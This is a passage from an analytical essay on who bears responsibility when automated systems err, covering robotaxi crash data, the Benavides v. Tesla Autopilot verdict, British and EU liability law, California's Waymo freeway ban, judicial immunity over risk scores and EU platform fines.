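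Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to all this evidence. Their argument is clearest for mistakes in the data, because the Court of Justice confirmed in CK's case that Article 15 also lets people check the personal data behind a decision. It is much less clear that the law requires a bank to train 99 extra models.

### After a collision

A pedestrian cannot contest a driverless car's manoeuvre before it happens. If the car hits them, they can complain to a regulator or claim compensation, and in a lawsuit they generally have to prove their case. They don't need to be told that a machine was involved, and the company has no general duty to give them reasons, so their challenge depends heavily on the car's data.

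The UN rules of June 2026 require cars to have a data storage system for automated driving. UN News describes it as a way to record safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight, which suggests access for authorities more than for injured people. Regulation 157, the earlier rule for Level 3 cars, is more specific. Its recorder must log when the system switches on or off, each takeover request and its cause, emergency manoeuvres, serious faults and detected collisions, with the date and time of each. It does not have to store camera images or how the software classified objects around the car.

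This log can settle whether the person or the system was driving, which matters most to the person in the driver's seat. A pedestrian often needs more information. After the Tempe crash, investigators needed detailed data from Uber's test car to show that the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. A log like the one in Regulation 157 would have shown little more than that the system was on and when the collision happened.

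Regulation 157 leaves access to a car's stored data to national law. In Germany, the car's owner must arrange for the data to go to anyone who needs them for a legal claim over a crash involving that car. The data must be kept for three years after a crash, instead of the usual six months. In the United States, a 2015 federal law treats the data in a car's event data recorder, which captures information such as speed and braking just before a crash, as the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to get them. A robotaxi's owner is usually the company that an injured pedestrian wants to sue. The data may be hard to get even in a lawsuit, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* found.

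American crash reports are easier to get. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Since a 2025 amendment, companies have had five days to report the more serious crashes, including those that kill someone or involve a pedestrian. They previously had one day for many of these.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items that an injured pedestrian would want, as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. In the order's first years, Tesla routinely kept its written accounts secret, while Waymo's were mostly public.

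The companies also write the reports themselves. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

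## Who answers for a wrong decision

Cruise was fined $500,000 for misleading a regulator. By then it had paid the pedestrian a settlement, reportedly of more than $8 million. It also lost its California permits to test and run cars without a human driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. Here one company compensated the victim, was punished and had to stop its cars, but these burdens usually fall on different people, and sometimes nobody bears them.

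| Decision | Who pays the person harmed | Who can face punishment | Who can stop the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 car, United States | The driver or their insurer, and the manufacturer if the car was defective | Mainly the driver | The driver, for one car, or the federal regulator, through a recall |
| Self-driving car, Britain | The car's insurer | The company behind the system and some of its staff | Ministers, by suspending the authorisation |
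| Robotaxi, California | The company or its insurer | The company | The company or the state's DMV |
| Risk score at sentencing, United States | Usually nobody | Usually nobody | The judge, for one defendant, or the state that adopted the tool |
| Removed post, EU | The platform, if the user proves a loss in court | The platform | The platform, or the Commission by ordering changes |

### The nearest human

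Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame despite having had limited control, while the technology keeps its reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they had inferred the level from another tank. Managers had also known for weeks about the faulty pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks of the accident, newspapers were blaming human error.

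Blame does not always fall on the human operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the software. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known that the machine had failed. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. People are quicker to assign blame when a crash is on film and someone was in the driver's seat. Days after the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, two months before federal investigators described the software's failures.

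Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In Tempe, public blame and criminal liability matched: the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no criminal liability for Uber. A civil jury in Florida divided responsibility differently.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was the driver and had to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph area and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

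Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider two alleged design defects, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains: drivers could switch Autopilot on where Tesla's instructions told them not to use it, and the car did too little to check that they were paying attention. When McGee ignored its warnings, Autopilot shut off, but he could get it back by shifting into park and then drive. This had happened 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on the fatal trip. An expert for the victims testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

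In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida law makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million of that, with $23.1 million going to Angulo and $19.5 million to Benavides's estate. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

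Tesla (2025) asked the judge to throw out the verdict. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. It also argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that such verdicts would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features.

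The point about other cars is a fair answer to the claim that the Tesla should have braked for an SUV parked off the road, but a poor answer to the claim about the lockout, which required no better sensors. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that, among other things, could suspend Autopilot's steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. A suspension might not have changed what McGee did that evening, but Tesla's system had already locked him out 23 times, which was ample evidence that the warnings weren't working on him.

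The trial also involved a dispute over crash data. Within moments of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras detected and then marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that in 2024 a hacker working with the lawyers found it in data copied from the car's Autopilot computer, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the snapshot was intentional, but she ordered the company to repay the cost of recovering the data.

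The snapshot shows that the car detected the SUV from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the victims' lawyers stressed that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. Both sides relied on evidence that the jury would not have seen without the hacker, because the lawyers had been preparing for trial without it.

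In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. A trade association of manufacturers supports the appeal, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

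Tesla also argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes. If the appeals court accepted only that argument, the total would fall to about $170 million.

### Paying the victim first

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the damage. The victim does not need to prove that the software was defective, but gets less if partly to blame. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer (Herbert Smith Freehills, *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*). Any argument about a missing snapshot would be between the insurer and the manufacturer, after the victim had been compensated.

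The rule would not cover a car like McGee's, because a Level 2 car does not legally drive itself. It will have no effect until cars qualify as self-driving under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

That Act protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light while the person is reading, the person commits no offence. The protection can continue after the person takes over. Someone who takes the wheel half a second before the car enters the junction is not guilty if the car's earlier driving caused the offence and they then drive as a careful driver would.

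The protection ends when the time for answering a takeover request runs out, unless the car then breaks the rules on what it must do if nobody responds. It does not cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car illegally parked, or tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

To claim immunity in court, users-in-charge must prove that the car was driving itself and that their time to take over had not run out. They will usually need the car's log for this, so they may lose their immunity if they cannot get it.

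When the immunity applies, the Act does not shift the driving offence to the authorised self-driving entity. The entity faces regulatory sanctions instead, including compliance notices, orders to put matters right, fines and suspension of its authorisation, according to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*.

The toughest penalties concern information. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company commits a crime if it gives ministers false safety information or withholds information it must provide. The person it nominated as responsible for the information is also guilty, unless they took all reasonable precautions, and so are senior managers who agreed to the offence. These individuals face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of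 dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

The EU is making it easier to sue the manufacturer. Member states must write its 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

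Two of its rules would have changed the Benavides case. Once the victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. The manufacturer's liability is also not reduced when a third party, such as a careless driver, contributed to the accident. On the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million and would have had to pursue McGee for his share. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts would probably value the losses much lower.

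Tesla's argument that no other car in 2019 could have avoided the crash would also count for less. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not just because competitors sold the same thing.

### One permit for the whole fleet

Until July 2026, police in California could cite only a licensed human for a moving violation, so officers in San Bruno who saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn had nobody to cite. Since 1 July, police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance". The Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* explains that the DMV reviews each notice and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

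A notice therefore works more like a report to a licensing authority than like a speeding ticket. This makes sense because a fine is meant to change a driver's behaviour, and only the company can change the software that drives all its cars.

On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV found that Waymo's driverless cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and changed the company's permit to bar them from every freeway in California, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

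Similar incidents had happened before. In May Waymo paused freeway rides because of construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the November incidents happened after Waymo took corrective action and despite an earlier restriction.

The legal basis is California's permit system. The Vehicle Code requires DMV approval for driverless cars on public roads, and regulations adopted in 2026 let the department limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive when public safety requires it. Waymo could dispute the finding of an imminent hazard, or argue that a problem with construction zones doesn't justify a ban on all freeways. California courts can review state agencies' decisions, but judges usually give weight to an agency's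 technical judgement, and a lawsuit could easily take longer than a software fix.

Waymo has said it is working with the DMV to resume freeway service, which requires showing that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has suspended freeway rides in other states, where the order does not apply. It still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Its cars continue to carry passengers on California's surface streets, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Both the ban and the suspension elsewhere were in force in mid-November.

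Because of the order, some passengers will now travel on freeways in cars with human drivers. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the same were true on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel, most of it probably on city streets, and is weak evidence of the danger to a road crew working in a closed lane. The DMV had also already seen one round of fixes fail.

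### Judges, lawyers and the makers of scores

A judge who jails someone because of a flawed risk score almost never has to pay damages. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing and without the girl's knowledge. The US Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue him for damages, because judges are immune for judicial acts unless they clearly lack all jurisdiction. English judges have similar protection. Immunity lets judges decide freely, without fear of lawsuits from the losing side. If judges feared being sued whenever they disagreed with a risk score, they would have a strong reason to follow it.

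The usual remedy for a wrong court ruling is an appeal, which can change the outcome but brings no compensation. Discipline is also limited, because the complaints system for US federal judges is not meant for objections to the merits of a ruling. The judges who withdrew rulings with AI errors in 2025 corrected the rulings and changed their procedures.

Lawyers get less protection for the same mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by those cases. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge in Alabama thought that fines were not deterring lawyers, so she removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings or, for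 the most serious conduct, a police investigation.

These penalties have not stopped the problem. By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases with AI-invented material. Many of them involved people without lawyers, and chatbot use grew quickly, so the penalties may still deter some lawyers.

Someone harmed by a wrong risk score has far fewer options. An American prisoner generally can't claim damages for an unlawful sentence until a court has overturned it, under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994). After *Loomis*, it is very difficult for a Wisconsin defendant to overturn a sentence because of the risk score if the judge gave independent reasons for the sentence. Several federal appeals courts have also given immunity to the probation officers who prepare sentencing reports.

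June Rodgers sued the foundation that made the Public Safety Assessment after a man whom a New Jersey court had released allegedly killed her son. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected her claim because the assessment was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. It was not a tangible object, and the foundation did not distribute it commercially.

The EU's new directive would remove the first obstacle because it counts software as a product. But Rodgers would still have to prove that the score was defective and that the judge would otherwise have kept the man in jail. A defendant wrongly held because of a score would have a harder time, since the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not lost liberty.

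The European Convention on Human Rights gives victims of unlawful detention a right to compensation from the state. This right is limited because the European Court of Human Rights does not automatically treat detention as unlawful when a higher court later overturns the detention order.

### Fines for platforms

Platforms have a different kind of immunity. In the EU, a company that hosts users' posts is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. A sufficiently clear notice from a user counts as knowledge. The platform therefore has a reason to remove a doubtful post after a complaint, and usually loses little if the removal is wrong. The Digital Services Act allows users to claim compensation for losses caused by a breach, but few could prove how much they lost when a post was deleted.

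In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could not use the immunity to escape its GDPR duties over an advertisement that exposed a woman's personal data.

Regulators can punish a platform whose system for handling notices or complaints is faulty, even if no single decision was unlawful. The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would have been nearly $10 billion based on its 2024 revenue. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned its blue verification badges, its advertising database and researchers' access to data, not its moderation decisions.

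In October 2025 the Commission published preliminary findings that Meta's Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content and used misleading design that could discourage people from reporting it. It also objected to their appeals process. Meta's commitments on appeals became binding on 30 November 2026, and if Meta breaks them, the Commission can fine it without first proving the original breach.

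If a case under the Act ends with commitments, the company is not found guilty or fined for its past conduct. People who lost accounts without being able to explain themselves get a better form to use in future but no money, and if they sue, they can't cite a final decision against Meta.

The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, so the process took two years and seven months. California's DMV restricted Waymo six days after the first November incident. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a car in a construction zone can kill someone immediately and an authority that intervenes in moderation may itself restrict speech. But a faulty appeals system affects people every day it stays in use.

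### A named person or the person in control

Supporters of naming a responsible human argue that people take more care when they have something to lose, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave volunteers a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors.

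Accountability can also make people follow the machine more closely. Just before an election, some bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study followed more of the algorithm's advice to detain. They seem to have protected themselves from blame without making better decisions.

Holding people responsible does least to improve their attention. McGee knew that he was supposed to watch the road, and a crash threatened him far more than any fine. The drivers who hit an obstacle in Volvo's test-track experiment were already looking straight at it, so telling them that they were responsible would have done little to improve their attention. Aviation is a partial counterexample. US rules have long made the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish accepts that flying has become much safer with automation. But pilots also have extensive training and a colleague beside them, and independent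 investigators examine crashes, so the rule on responsibility can't explain all of the improvement.

The alternative is to assign responsibility according to control, which is fairer but harder to apply when several people share control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that a trade-off is unavoidable. If a person can only let a system continue or stop it, it's easy to say what they did, but they have little influence on the result. If the person and the system pass the work back and forth many times, the person has more influence and the process is easier to explain, but it's hard to tell whose choice caused an error. The Florida jury answered such a question by dividing responsibility into percentages, after a three-week trial and with data it almost didn't get.

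Britain's insurance rule shows that victims can be compensated before anyone decides who was to blame. Punishment can then be limited to failures a person could have avoided. It is reasonable to hold a lawyer personally responsible for not checking six citations, or a manager for misleading a regulator. The same is true of a driver who ignores a clear takeover request for longer than the rules allow. It is much less reasonable to punish someone for failing to stay alert through hours of uneventful supervision, unless the employer or manufacturer that designed the task is also held responsible.

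Courts could adopt the British idea for risk scores. The state would compensate a person kept in jail because of a miscalculated score, then recover the money from the vendor if the tool was at fault. This would give the state a reason to test tools before buying them. It would work for a wrong entry or a software bug, because someone can recalculate the score. It would not help a person whose score was calculated correctly but predicted wrongly, since nobody can show what that person would have done if released.
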